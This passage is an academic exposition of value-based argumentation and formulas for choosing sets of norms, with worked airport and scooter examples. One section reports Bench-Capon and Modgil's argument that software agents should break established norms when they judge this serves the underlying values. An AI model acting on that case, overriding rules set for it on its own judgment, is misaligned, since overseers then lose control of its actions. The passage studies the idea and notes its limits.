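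The methods also differ when the town has not ranked all its values. Suppose it ranks safety above privacy but has not yet placed freedom of movement, and three arguments are in play:

- Parking, from safety: companies should park scooters outside the pedestrian zone.
- No records, from privacy: companies should not store journeys.
- Journeys, from freedom of movement: companies should store journeys and park scooters where riders need them.

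Journeys and No records attack each other. If riders need scooters inside the pedestrian zone, Journeys and Parking attack each other too. This has the same structure as an abstract example of Kaci and van der Torre's, with these results:

| Method | Levels, highest first | Accepted if Journeys conflicts only with No records | Accepted if it also conflicts with Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Parking and Journeys; No records | Parking, Journeys | nothing |
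| Pessimistic | Parking; No records and Journeys | Parking | Parking, No records |

The optimistic method accepts more than the pessimistic method in one case and less in the other. Each adds a preference that the town never expressed. The optimistic method ranks freedom of movement above privacy, and the pessimistic method ranks it below safety.

A complete and consistent ordering of values can become inconsistent when arguments promote several of them. Suppose the town ranks safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy. Argument X promotes safety and freedom of movement, Y promotes safety and privacy, and Z promotes freedom of movement and privacy. On the best-against-best reading, ranking safety above freedom of movement requires the best safety argument to outrank both X and Z, so it must be Y. Ranking freedom of movement above privacy requires the best argument for freedom of movement to outrank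 both Y and Z, so it must be X. The two requirements contradict each other, since the first places Y above X and the second places X above Y.

Kaci and van der Torre respond by putting all three arguments on one level, so values no longer affect the outcome. If Z conflicts with both X and Y, the two coherent positions are {X, Y} and {Z}. They suggest that one might prefer {X, Y} because both its members promote safety, but they find it hard to decide which values a set promotes. They are inclined to count only the values that all its members share. In the scooter town, {Helmet, No records} would then promote no value, although one of its norms promotes safety and the other privacy.

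### Whose life and whose money

The Paris model could represent a conflict of interests because it separated Katie's comfort from Trevor's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon separate values in the same way in the case of Hal, the diabetic who takes Carla's insulin. They recognise two values, life and freedom (having money to act with), and treat Hal's and Carla's separately. They assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom, but an agent may rank its own freedom above somebody else's life.

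What Hal should do depends on who has money. If he has some, he can compensate Carla before she needs the insulin, and if she has some, she can replace it herself. If neither has any, one of them will die. Atkinson and Bench-Capon build thirteen arguments from the pattern and its critical questions, and test them against five orderings. The table shows the results when Hal knows the facts.

| Hal's ordering, highest first | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
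|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial: both lives, then both freedoms | leaves it | takes it | takes it and pays | takes it, and may pay or not |
| Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | takes it | takes it | takes it and pays | takes it without paying |
| Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | takes it | takes it | takes it without paying | takes it without paying |
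| Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | leaves it | takes it | takes it and pays | takes it and pays |
| Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | leaves it | leaves it | takes it only if he pays | takes it only if he pays |

All five orderings rank life above freedom for each person, so a model with only those two general values could not distinguish a self-interested Hal from a selfish one. Yet when only Hal has money, whether Carla lives depends on which of the two he is. The sacrificial Hal dies so that Carla does not have to pay for new insulin.

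Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the impartial ordering morally correct. Under it, Hal must leave the insulin when neither he nor Carla has money, because the argument from Carla's life attacks the argument from Hal's, nothing attacks it in return, and in a VAF an attack between equally ranked values succeeds. Yet one person dies either way, and an impartial observer has no reason to prefer either death. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that Hal cannot know whether Carla has money, and that his death would be a waste if she does. They therefore judge that a penniless Hal who takes the insulin acts excusably, though not correctly.

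If Hal has money, he faces the same uncertainty. If he keeps the money and Carla turns out to have her own, he has done nothing wrong. If she has none, only the selfish ordering supports his choice. He can be sure of acting acceptably only if he pays.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon then ask what the law should require. Citizens are equal before the law, so a legislator has to use the impartial ordering. They consider four laws for anyone in Hal's position:

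| Law | Problem |
|---|---|
| He must take the insulin | He may let Carla die by not paying, and the law favours his life over hers when neither has money |
| He must not take it unless he pays | He dies when only Carla has money |
| He may take it, and must pay if he can | When both have money, it favours Carla |
| He must take it, and must pay if he can | It favours Hal when neither has money, and Carla when both do |

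None of these laws is both even-handed and successful in every situation. The third comes closest, and a legislature might accept its bias towards Carla to stop a selfish Hal from letting her die. Alternatively, it could permit Hal both to take the insulin and to pay, and trust him to behave decently. This choice depends on how far the legislature trusts its citizens, and the ordering of values does not settle it.

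Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a simulation that adds a state that can supply insulin and fine Hal. When the state will save Carla, her life is no longer in danger, so Hal never pays her voluntarily unless he is noble or sacrificial. They suggest giving the agents a further value, avoiding the stigma of a fine. Even a selfish Hal will pay if he cares enough about avoiding that stigma.

### Deriving norms from values

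Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* (2016) used the same kind of model to explain why a society might have the norms it has. Its example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, who each spend the summer either working or playing. Food is freely available in summer, and a summer's work produces more than enough for one winter, but none of it keeps until the following summer. Anyone who has played must ask the other for food in winter, and dies if the other refuses.

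Playing brings pleasure now but puts the player's life at risk, so agents who rank life above pleasure have a reason to work. Their society could adopt a norm that forbids playing. Some agents would still be tempted to play, since another agent might share food with them. Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapse unless agents punish those who break them and those who fail to punish. The society therefore needs a second norm, which forbids giving food.

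If life and pleasure are the only values, an ant that refuses food ranks its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon finds that selfish, so he adds justice as a value and ranks it above the other's life. Refusing food promotes justice, so the second norm now has a moral justification. The parable of the Prodigal Son has the same structure, but the father feeds the son who wasted his inheritance. Adding mercy and ranking it above justice would support a different norm, which obliges agents to meet a first request for food but not a second.

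Bench-Capon goes on to sketch larger societies with landlords, money and paid entertainers, adding values as they become necessary. The result is an ordering of eight values:

life ≻ honesty ≻ culture ≻ generosity ≻ deference ≻ justice ≻ pleasure ≻ frivolity

Honesty supports a norm of keeping agreements, and generosity supports giving alms to those who cannot support themselves. However, this ordering puts life above justice, while the norm against feeding the grasshopper required justice above life. Bench-Capon still wants to distinguish people who cannot work from people who choose not to, but the ordering no longer gives a reason to let the second group starve.

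Bench-Capon introduces justice as a value because the society needs a norm of punishment and its existing values do not justify one. If we may add a value and choose its rank whenever a norm lacks support, we can justify almost any norm. The model shows which ordering of values a society would need in order to accept its norms, but we need separate evidence that the society has that ordering.

### When to break a norm

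Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that software agents should be able to break norms as well as follow them. Designers usually either make forbidden actions impossible or attach penalties to them. Bollards, for example, can keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. If someone has a heart attack there, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, demoting the safety they were meant to promote. An agent that represents the values a norm serves can recognise when following the norm would demote them.

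Their main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A driver comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Both drivers can stop safely. Each has five options: continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. That makes twenty-five joint actions, which fall into these groups:

| The driver's action | The oncoming driver's action | Effect on values |
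|---|---|---|
| continues or slows | any | the driver hits the obstacle, which demotes the driver's progress and safety |
| stops | any | demotes the driver's progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows | a head-on collision demotes the progress and safety of both |
| changes lane | stops | demotes the oncoming driver's progress |
| changes lane | changes lane | demotes the oncoming driver's progress and safety |
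| changes lane | mounts the pavement | may demote pedestrians' safety |
| mounts the pavement | any | may demote pedestrians' safety |

The driver obeys the rule in the first two rows and breaks it in the others. Obeying always demotes the driver's progress, a value the rule exists to promote, so the driver has a reason to consider breaking it. Changing lane works well only if the oncoming driver stops. A driver who cares more about safety will stop and wait, as Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most people to do. A reckless driver may pull out and rely on the other driver being less reckless.

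If there were no oncoming car, the driver could change lane and proceed without endangering anyone. Stopping would give up progress for no gain in safety, and mounting the pavement might injure a pedestrian. The driver should therefore break the rule by changing lane, whether they rank progress or safety first.

The ordering matters when there is an oncoming car, but it may not be enough. The driver must also judge how likely the other driver is to stop, and how much risk to accept to avoid a delay. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest either arguing about what the other driver will do or calculating expected values. The calculation requires numbers that an ordering does not contain. Some other models of agents start with numbers. For instance, *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, gives each value an importance between −1 and 1.

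Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that no list of exceptions to a rule is ever complete. This is their reply to the possible objection that the rule in the example is just badly drafted, and that a better one would let drivers pass an obstacle when the road is clear. They accept that agents should follow established norms most of the time, and that an exception worked out once can become part of the norm. Their method considers norms one at a time and does not address which norms a society should enact together.

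When a transition promotes several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil compare only the most preferred one. They know of earlier proposals for comparing whole sets of values but see no consensus on which is best.

### Acceptable values and acceptable orderings

If an agent may break norms for the sake of its values, its trustworthiness depends on those values. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore require both an acceptable set of values and an acceptable ordering of them. An acceptable set alone is not enough, as the example of Hal shows. The selfish Hal recognises the same values as the impartial Hal, but he lets Carla die because he ranks his own money above her life.

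They expect several orderings to be acceptable, as with drivers who differ somewhat in how they weigh progress against safety. Other orderings are not acceptable in any society they would recognise as moral. One example lets the ant hire the grasshopper to sing all summer and then refuse to pay, even though it has food to spare.

Bench-Capon and Modgil look for an acceptable ordering of values in the society where the agent will act. Court decisions often reveal how judges rank values, and fables and parables teach people which values to put first. The two do not propose using machine learning to extract norms from large collections of cases, because machine learning finds what usually happens, and they are interested in the exceptional cases where an agent should break a norm. They accept that their sources may support several orderings and think some variety among agents could be useful.

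They also say the lessons of such stories leave little room for doubt. Their own two examples conflict, though each lesson may be clear on its own. In the fable the ant is right to refuse food, which puts justice above mercy, but in the parable the father is right to give it, which reverses that order. A designer who consulted both stories would still have to decide which value to rank higher.

An agent that takes its ordering of values from society also takes on that society's injustices. In Bench-Capon's example of a feudal society, the powerful have a duty to promote culture and everyone else has a duty to feed them. The arrangement lasts because the poor value deference. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a verse from a children's hymn in which God assigns the rich man to his castle and the poor man to his gate. An agent that learned its values from that society's songs would consider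 the arrangement moral.

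## A formula for ranking sets of norms, 2017

In 2017 Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues turned the choice of which norms to enact into a calculation. Bench-Capon and Modgil's driver decides whether to follow one norm already in force, but a council or a border authority has to choose among many candidate norms and can enact only some combinations of them. The authority states how the candidates are related, lists the values each one promotes and ranks those values. A formula then gives every norm system a score, and standard software finds the sound norm system with the highest score.

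### The norm net

A norm net is a pair ⟨N, R⟩, where N is the set of candidate norms and R contains three relations between pairs of norms:

- Exclusivity: the two norms are incompatible.
- Substitutability: the two norms are interchangeable.
- Generalisation: the first norm is more general than the second and covers everything the second regulates.

Exclusivity and substitutability hold in both directions, while generalisation holds in only one. No pair of norms may appear in more than one relation.

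Generalisation links a norm only to the norms directly below it. Suppose a helmet rule for all riders generalises one for riders under eighteen, which generalises one for riders under sixteen. Both broader rules are then ancestors of the narrowest. Substitutability is transitive, so if one norm can replace a second and the second can replace a third, the first and third count as interchangeable. Incompatibility need not be transitive, because one norm may conflict with two others that are compatible with each other.

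With these relations, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues define soundness in three steps:

- A norm system is conflict-free if no two of its norms are exclusive.
- It is non-redundant if it contains no norm together with one of its ancestors, and no two norms connected by a chain of substitutions.
- It is sound if it is both conflict-free and non-redundant.

Any single norm meets these conditions, so a sound norm system always exists.

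The definition does not rule out one kind of redundancy. Two narrow norms may together do everything that a broader one does, even though neither is an ancestor of the other. The calculation therefore adds a constraint that forbids selecting all the norms that a given norm directly generalises. Taken literally, this constraint is too strict when a norm generalises only one other. A town whose general helmet rule covered only one narrower rule, for riders under eighteen, could never enact the narrower rule, even alone. In their 2020 paper, Serramia and colleagues apply the constraint only to norms that directly generalise at least two others, and make it part of the definition of soundness. We use "sound" in this later sense.

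Even the later version assumes that the narrower norms cover everything the general one does. If the town's two narrower helmet rules were for riders under eighteen and for tourists, neither would apply to adult residents. Together they would not amount to a general helmet rule, but the constraint would still forbid enacting both.

### Five rules for an airport border

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the model with border control at an international airport. There are five candidate norms and two values.

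| Norm | Rule | Value promoted |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | Permission(all passengers, cross the border) | free movement |
| n₂ | Obligation(all passengers, register their passport) | safety |
| n₃ | Obligation(all passengers, fill in a form) | safety |
| n₄ | Obligation(locals, fill in a form) | safety |
| n₅ | Obligation(visitors, fill in a form) | safety |

Norm n₁ allows passengers to cross without doing anything else, so it is exclusive with n₂ and n₃, which both require them to do something. Norms n₂ and n₃ are substitutable because either would let the authority monitor who crosses. Norm n₃ generalises n₄ and n₅.

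The five norms form thirty-one non-empty norm systems. Removing those with conflicts, ancestors or substitutes leaves twelve. The extra constraint removes the three that contain both n₄ and n₅, because together they make every passenger fill in the form. Nine sound norm systems remain: the five single norms, {n₁, n₄}, {n₁, n₅}, {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅}.

### Turning an order of values into numbers

To rank these norm systems, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues make two assumptions about values. First, values are "not connected objects", meaning they have no relationships with each other, such as complementarity. Second, the society has a total order of values, with no ties, written v₁ ≻ v₂ ≻ … ≻ v_|V|. A function val gives the set of values that each norm promotes, and every norm must promote at least one.

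Each value then receives a number:

u(vᵢ) = 1 + the sum of u(vₖ) for every k > i

The least preferred value has nothing below it, so it gets 1. The next gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the one above that gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The number doubles at every step. To see why, separate vᵢ₊₁ from the other values below vᵢ:

u(vᵢ) = u(vᵢ₊₁) + (1 + the sum of u(vₖ) for every k > i + 1)

The part in brackets is the definition of u(vᵢ₊₁), so u(vᵢ) = 2u(vᵢ₊₁). There are |V| − i steps from the lowest value up to vᵢ, which gives

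u(vᵢ) = 2^(|V|−i)

A norm's value support is the sum of the numbers of the values it promotes, and a norm system's value support is the sum over its norms:

u(n) = the sum of u(v) for every v in val(n)

u(Ω) = the sum of u(n) for every n in Ω

One norm system ranks above another if and only if its value support is higher. This step lifts preferences over single values to preferences over sets of norms.

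In the scooter town, safety gets 4, freedom of movement 2 and privacy 1. Helmet and Register therefore score 4 each, Anonymous scores 3 and No records scores 1. The best sound norm system is {Helmet, Register, No records}, which scores 9. The second best, {Helmet, Anonymous, No records}, scores 8.

This calculation leaves out the privacy that Register takes away, because val records only the values that a norm promotes. Subtracting 1 for the lost privacy would tie the two norm systems at 8. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) likewise criticizes the model for leaving out the possibility of violating values, and for treating values simplistically. The paper is mistaken in also claiming that the model does not account for actions that satisfy several values, since val returns a set. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues themselves listed negative support as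 future work.

### Responsiveness and monotonicity

Preferences between single items don't determine how to rank sets of them. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) give the example of choosing a committee of variable size. Someone who prefers candidate x to candidate y may want both if both are good, but will want x alone if y is bad. Any rule that lifts preferences from items to sets therefore adds something to the original preferences. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that their rule has two properties.

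The first is responsiveness, which means that replacing a norm with a better one improves the norm system. Suppose Ω contains n but not m, and u(m) > u(n). Let Ω′ be the rest of Ω, without n. Then

u(Ω) = u(Ω′) + u(n) < u(Ω′) + u(m)

and the right-hand side is the value support of the norm system that has m in place of n.

The second is monotonicity, which means that adding a norm always improves the norm system. Every value has a number of at least 1 and every norm promotes at least one value, so each additional norm raises value support by at least 1.

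The proof of responsiveness relies only on adding up the scores of norms, so it would work with any scores, including negative ones. Monotonicity depends on values having positive numbers and on every norm promoting at least one value. If Register had a negative score, adding it would make a norm system worse, but the ranking would still be responsive.

A council's preferences can also be monotonic without being responsive. Suppose the scooter town considers a further norm, Report, which requires hire companies to give police the names of riders who injure someone. Register and Report might improve safety a lot together, but little on their own. The council could then prefer Helmet alone to Report alone, but prefer Register and Report to Register and Helmet. No formula that adds up a fixed score for each norm can represent these preferences. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object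 Reallocation* (2024) explains that responsive preferences rule out complementarities, because the ranking of two items cannot depend on what accompanies them.

Monotonicity means that every norm adds value support, so the set of all the candidates always scores highest. In the border example, enacting all five norms would score 6. Any reason to leave a norm out therefore has to come from soundness or a budget, not from the formula. The two properties also apply to norm systems that the town could not enact. For example, replacing No records with Register in {Anonymous, No records} raises value support from 4 to 7, even though Register and Anonymous are incompatible.

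The short version of the paper in the 2017 conference proceedings leaves out moral values. In it, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues describe the candidate norms as "individually desirable". Monotonicity is reasonable if they are, just as a larger committee is better when every candidate is good. It is less reasonable for an authority that also wants few, simple rules, unless the authority counts each extra rule as a disadvantage.

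### What the two assumptions contribute

The total order does not appear in either proof, but the formula uses it earlier to determine which values rank below a given one. If a society ranked safety and freedom of movement equally, the authority would have to put one above the other before numbering them, and the higher one would then count twice as much.

The assumption that values are unconnected justifies adding their numbers. Suppose the scooter town listed health as a fourth value, separate from safety. A helmet prevents head injuries, so Helmet would promote both values, and the formula would count the same benefit twice. The sum can also be too low if two values are worth more together than separately.

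Even the airport's two values look connected, since checks on passengers promote safety by restricting movement. Serramia (2018), in *Ethics in norm decision making*, acknowledges that the model leaves out relations between values and suggests that these may cause some of the relations between norms. Later models drop the assumption that values are unconnected.

### The best rules for the border

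Suppose that the airport's society prefers free movement to safety and that nothing but values matters. Free movement gets 2 and safety gets 1.

| Sound norm systems | Value support |
|---|---|
| {n₁, n₄} and {n₁, n₅} | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| {n₁} | 2 |
| {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅} | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| {n₂}, {n₃}, {n₄} and {n₅} | 1 |

The two best solutions both let everyone cross the border freely and require either the locals or the visitors to fill in a form. If the society preferred safety instead, the best solutions would be {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅}, with 4 each.

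Without the extra constraint, {n₁, n₄, n₅} would win with 4. Everyone could cross without doing anything further but would also have to fill in a form. The two official solutions contain the same contradiction on a smaller scale. Under {n₁, n₄}, locals may cross with no further action but must also fill in a form. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues declared n₁ exclusive with n₃ for exactly this reason, but did not declare it exclusive with n₄ or n₅.

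The method cannot safely fill in the missing incompatibilities by itself, because a norm that conflicts with a general rule may be compatible with a narrower one. For example, letting visitors cross freely would conflict with requiring a form from all passengers, but not with requiring one from locals. The authority therefore has to check every pair. Five norms make ten pairs, but the two thousand proposals on Madrid's portal would make almost two million. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that authorities can identify the relations, and in the longer version of their paper they suggest automating this in future.

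If n₁ is also exclusive with n₄ and n₅, it cannot be combined with any other norm. The set {n₁} scores 2, the same as {n₂, n₄} and {n₂, n₅}. A society that puts free movement first would then have no reason to prefer an open border to one where everybody registers a passport and half the passengers also fill in a form. Serramia and colleagues kept the original relations in 2018 and again gave {n₁, n₄} as an example of a sound norm system, but in 2020 they changed the example to make n₁ exclusive with every other norm.

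### When the formula is lexicographic

A lexicographic comparison starts with the most important item and moves to the next only to break a tie, just as dictionaries order words letter by letter. The doubling numbers seem to guarantee this kind of comparison. *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) defines lexicographic valuations as additive ones in which each item is worth more than all the lower-ranked items together. The formula meets this condition for values, since u(vᵢ) is always one more than the total for the values below vᵢ.

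Each value counts only once towards a norm's score, so the formula always ranks single norms in lexicographic order. Written in binary, the score has one digit for each value. In the scooter town, Helmet is 100, Anonymous is 011 and No records is 001. The larger of two scores is the one with a 1 in the first place where they differ.

The same holds for two norm systems if no value appears more than once within either of them. Let vᵢ be the most preferred value that only one of them promotes. The system that promotes vᵢ gains u(vᵢ) from it. The other can gain at most the sum of all the lower numbers, u(vᵢ) − 1, so it must have the lower score.

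This argument fails once several norms in a set promote the same value, because each of them adds that value's number again. Two norms that promote only freedom of movement score 4, as much as one that promotes only safety, and three score 6. In general, one norm for vᵢ scores as much as two for the next value down, four for the value after that, and so on. Serramia and colleagues later criticised the formula because many norms for a minor value can outscore one for a major value.

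Counting a value each time a norm promotes it also decided the result in the scooter town. {Helmet, Register, No records} scored 9 because it promotes safety twice. If each value counted only once, it would score 5, for safety and privacy. {Helmet, Anonymous, No records} promotes all three values, so it would score 7 and rank first. The town's ordering of values does not determine which way of counting is right.

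The ordering also doesn't explain why one norm for a value should be worth exactly two for the next. The numbers 100, 10 and 1 express the same preferences as 4, 2 and 1, and also make each value worth more than all the lower ones together. Both sets of numbers rank norm systems the same way as long as no value repeats, but they can disagree when one does. In the border example, with n₁ incompatible with all the other norms, if free movement counts as 10 and safety as 1, {n₁} beats {n₂, n₄} by 10 to 2 instead of tying with it.

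The exchange rate even depends on values that none of the candidates promotes. Suppose the society adds courtesy to its values and ranks it between free movement and safety. The numbers become 4 for free movement, 2 for courtesy and 1 for safety, so {n₁} scores 4 and {n₂, n₄} still scores 2. The tie disappears, although the norms and the society's preference between free movement and safety have not changed.

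### Comparison with a value-based argumentation framework

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues adapted their definitions of values from Bench-Capon and Atkinson, but the two models use values in different ways.

| | VAF | 2017 model |
|---|---|---|
| What promotes values | arguments | norms |
| What val returns | one value | a non-empty set of values |
| How items conflict | one argument attacks another, and the attack may fail | two norms exclude each other, without exception |
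| Whose ordering | each audience has its own | the society has one |
| Result | the arguments an audience accepts | a number for every norm system |

A town cannot enact two incompatible norms, however it ranks its values, so the ranking only helps it decide which norm to give up. In a VAF, by contrast, an audience may accept two conflicting arguments.

Because val returns a set, the 2017 formula ranks Sealed register, which scores 5 for safety and privacy, above Register, which scores 4 for safety alone. Neither of Kaci and van der Torre's methods ranked Sealed register higher.

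The other major change is that support accumulates. Suppose someone proposes a norm called Lend, which lets riders pass a hired scooter to a friend. Lend promotes freedom of movement and is incompatible with Register, because the friend would be riding without registering. {Helmet, No records, Anonymous, Lend} now scores 10, more than the 9 for {Helmet, No records, Register}. The town gives up Register, although in a VAF the safety argument for it would still win.

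The models give the same result for uncontroversial proposals such as Helmet, which every audience in a VAF accepts. In the 2017 model, adding a candidate that is unrelated to the others always raises value support, so if cost is no concern, every best norm system contains it, whatever the order of values.

The two models also simplify differently when there is only one value. Bench-Capon notes in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that a VAF with a single value is the same as Dung's framework, in which every attack succeeds. In the 2017 model, every norm would then score 1, so the best norm system would be the sound one with the most norms.

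### Adding cost and representation

A VAF could not represent a limited budget, but the 2017 model can do so with one constraint. If the scooter town can afford any two of Helmet, Register and No records, but not all three, it should choose Helmet and Register, which together score 8. Either of the other pairs scores 5.

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues combine value support with two other criteria, cost and representation power. The cost of a norm system must stay within a budget b. Its representation power measures how much of the candidate list it covers, and they offer two versions of this measure. Inclusion power counts a norm and all those below it, so n₃ scores 3 and each of the others scores 1. Generalisation power gives 1 to a norm with nothing above it and divides a norm's score equally among the norms it directly generalises, so n₄ and n₅ score ½ each.

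The authority then chooses three weights that add up to 1 and looks for the sound norm system that maximises

w_r × (representation ÷ R) + w_c × (y − cost ÷ b) + w_v × (value support ÷ V*)

Here R is the total representation power of the norms that have no norm above them, and V* is the total value support of all the candidates. Dividing by these totals puts the three criteria on comparable scales. y is 1 if the authority selects at least one norm and 0 otherwise. Without y, selecting no norms would get the maximum score for low cost.

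Software can solve this as a linear program. Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the authority selects the norm and 0 if it does not. An incompatibility between nᵢ and nⱼ becomes the constraint xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1. Value support is a sum over norms, so it fits directly into the program. The program could also count each value only once, with one extra variable per value, so the method of calculation did not require support to accumulate.

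The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues show this by translating a known hard problem into norms. That problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no line between any two of them. If each point becomes a norm and each line an incompatibility between two norms, the largest sound norm system is the answer. They rely on existing commercial solvers, which can often handle such problems in practice.

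For the border, they assume a budget of 5 and costs of 0 for n₁, 5 for n₃ and 2 for each of the others. With generalisation power and equal weights for all three criteria, {n₁} scores 0.56 and {n₁, n₄} scores 0.53, so the extra form is no longer worth its cost unless the weight on cost falls below about 0.29. The society's ordering of values gives no guidance on this weight, so the authority has to choose it on other grounds. The balance also depends on the list of candidates. Every new proposal increases V*, even if nobody would enact it, so each unit of value support counts for less against cost.

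Costs need not be financial. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues consider raising the cost of n₁ to 6, because a country that doesn't check passports may have political problems with its neighbours. That exceeds the budget of 5, so the authority can't adopt n₁, however highly the society ranks free movement. But good relations with neighbours could equally be one of the society's values, and the authority would then have to rank them against free movement. Treating them as a cost can instead rule out a norm regardless of the values it promotes.

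Existing law can have the same effect. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues add two norms already in force at the airport. One forbids passengers to leave luggage unattended, and the other, n₇, requires them to go through passport control, which makes it exclusive with n₁. If the authority must keep both, it fixes their variables at 1, which rules out n₁. On values alone, the best additions are then {n₂, n₄} or {n₂, n₅}, so a society that puts free movement first would add two more safety norms. If the authority may repeal existing norms, it can treat them as ordinary candidates. In an example that considers only cost and representation, n₁ replaces passport control when it costs nothing, but the existing norms stay when it costs 6.

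## Incomplete orderings and degrees of promotion, 2018

The 2017 formula requires a total order of values and counts only the values that a norm promotes. In 2018 the same group of researchers dropped both restrictions, so an authority could leave values tied or uncompared and record how strongly each norm promotes or demotes each value.

The paper the group presented in February at AIES, a conference on artificial intelligence, ethics and society, still used the total order and the doubling numbers. A short companion paper by Serramia described the two changes as current work. Serramia and colleagues presented the new model in July at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

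### From a graph of preferences to numbers

The authority starts by drawing a graph with one point for each value. An arrow from one value to another means the society prefers the first, and a plain line means it ranks them equally. If no path connects two values, they are incomparable.

Serramia and colleagues give an example with four values. The society prefers v₁ to v₃ and ranks v₁ equal to v₄, but has no preferences involving v₂. The model turns this graph into numbers in three steps:

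1. Tied values must have the same relations to all other values. The society prefers v₁ to v₃, so the model adds an arrow from v₄ to v₃.
2. A coin toss turns each plain line into an arrow. Suppose it puts v₁ above v₄.
3. Each value gets a random number ε, greater than 0 and no greater than 1, plus the numbers of the values immediately below it:

u(vᵢ) = εᵢ + the sum of u(vⱼ) for every vⱼ immediately below vᵢ

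One value is immediately below another if no third value comes between them. In the example, v₃ gets ε₃, v₄ gets ε₄ + ε₃, and v₁ gets ε₁ + ε₄ + ε₃. Nothing is below v₂, so it gets only ε₂. If every random number were 1, v₁ would get 3, v₄ would get 2, and v₃ and v₂ would get 1 each. If the coin had landed the other way, v₁ and v₄ would have swapped numbers.

The coin toss and the random numbers are meant to prevent ties between sets of values. Serramia and colleagues consider the toss fair because each of two tied values has an equal chance of coming first. But when three values are tied, separate tosses can contradict one another. Two of the eight possible outcomes are circular, for example with safety above freedom of movement, freedom of movement above privacy, and privacy above safety. No numbers can fit a circular order, because each would have to be larger than the next all the way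 round. Drawing a single random order for the whole tied group would avoid this.

### Degrees of promotion and demotion

The function val now gives each norm a list of support rates, one for each value. A rate of 1 means that the norm totally promotes the value, −1 that it totally demotes it, and 0 that it has no effect. In Serramia's example, permission to put up a building in a park and permission to cut down a large forest both demote ecology, but the first demotes it less, so its rate would be closer to 0.

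A norm's value support is the sum, over all values, of its rate for the value times the value's number. A norm system's value support is still the sum over its norms. Here is the scooter town with the ordering safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy and every random number set to 1:

| Norm | Safety (3) | Freedom of movement (2) | Privacy (1) | Value support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
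| Register | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Anonymous | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No records | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

{Helmet, Anonymous, No records} now scores 7 and {Helmet, Register, No records} scores 6. The 2017 formula ranked them the other way round. Register now loses a point for demoting privacy, and safety is worth 3 instead of 4, which together reverse the order.

The rates require the authority to make finer judgements. Two norms that each promote safety at 0.5 count exactly as much as one that promotes it at 1. Serramia Amoros later acknowledged that decision makers may find it hard to put numbers on how a norm relates to a value, and worked on deriving the rates from judgements about actions.

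### The top value loses its lead

In the 2017 formula, a value's number was larger than those of all the lower values combined. The 2018 formula adds only the numbers of the values immediately below, which makes a large difference when the values form a chain. With four values and every random number set to 1, the two formulas give:

| Value | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 8 | 4 |
| v₂ | 4 | 3 |
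| v₃ | 2 | 2 |
| v₄ | 1 | 1 |

Under the 2017 numbers, a norm that promotes v₁ outranks one that promotes both v₂ and v₃, by 8 to 6. The 2018 numbers reverse this order, and the second norm ranks higher by 5 to 4.

With random numbers, v₂ and v₃ together outweigh v₁ whenever ε₃ + ε₄ is greater than ε₁. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens in five draws out of six. Even the two lowest values outweigh v₁ in one draw out of six.

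The result can therefore depend on chance even when the ordering has no ties or gaps. In the scooter town, Helmet's value support exceeds Anonymous's by the random number for safety minus the random number for privacy, so each norm has more support in half of all draws. When we count Register's demotion of privacy, Register has more support than Anonymous in only a quarter of draws. The council could run the same program twice on the same information and get different rules.

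Stating an extra preference can also weaken the top value. Suppose the town prefers safety to both of the other values but has not compared freedom of movement with privacy. Both are then immediately below safety, and safety's number includes both of theirs, so Helmet beats Anonymous in every draw. If the council then decides it prefers freedom of movement to privacy, Helmet wins only half the time, even though the new preference doesn't involve safety.

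Adding up all the lower values, as in 2017, would solve this problem. The top value would again outweigh the others combined whenever each value counts once. The model could still allow ties, gaps and degrees of promotion.

### The border example with demotion counted

Serramia and colleagues apply the model to the airport border from the 2017 paper. Norm n₁, which lets everyone cross without doing anything further, now totally promotes free movement and totally demotes safety. The other four norms, which require passengers to register a passport or fill in a form, do the reverse. The society prefers free movement to safety, so safety gets ε₂ and free movement gets ε₁ + ε₂.

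The value support of n₁ is (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁. Each of the other norms has ε₂ − (ε₁ + ε₂) = −ε₁. Adding these up for the norms in each of the nine sound norm systems gives that system's value support. The last column shows this sum divided by the model's normalising constant, the total value support of all the candidates.

| Sound norm systems | Counting only promotion | Counting demotion too | Divided by the constant |
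|---|---|---|---|
| {n₁} | ε₁ + ε₂ | ε₁ | −1/3 |
| {n₁, n₄} and {n₁, n₅} | ε₁ + 2ε₂ | 0 | 0 |
| {n₂}, {n₃}, {n₄} and {n₅} | ε₂ | −ε₁ | 1/3 |
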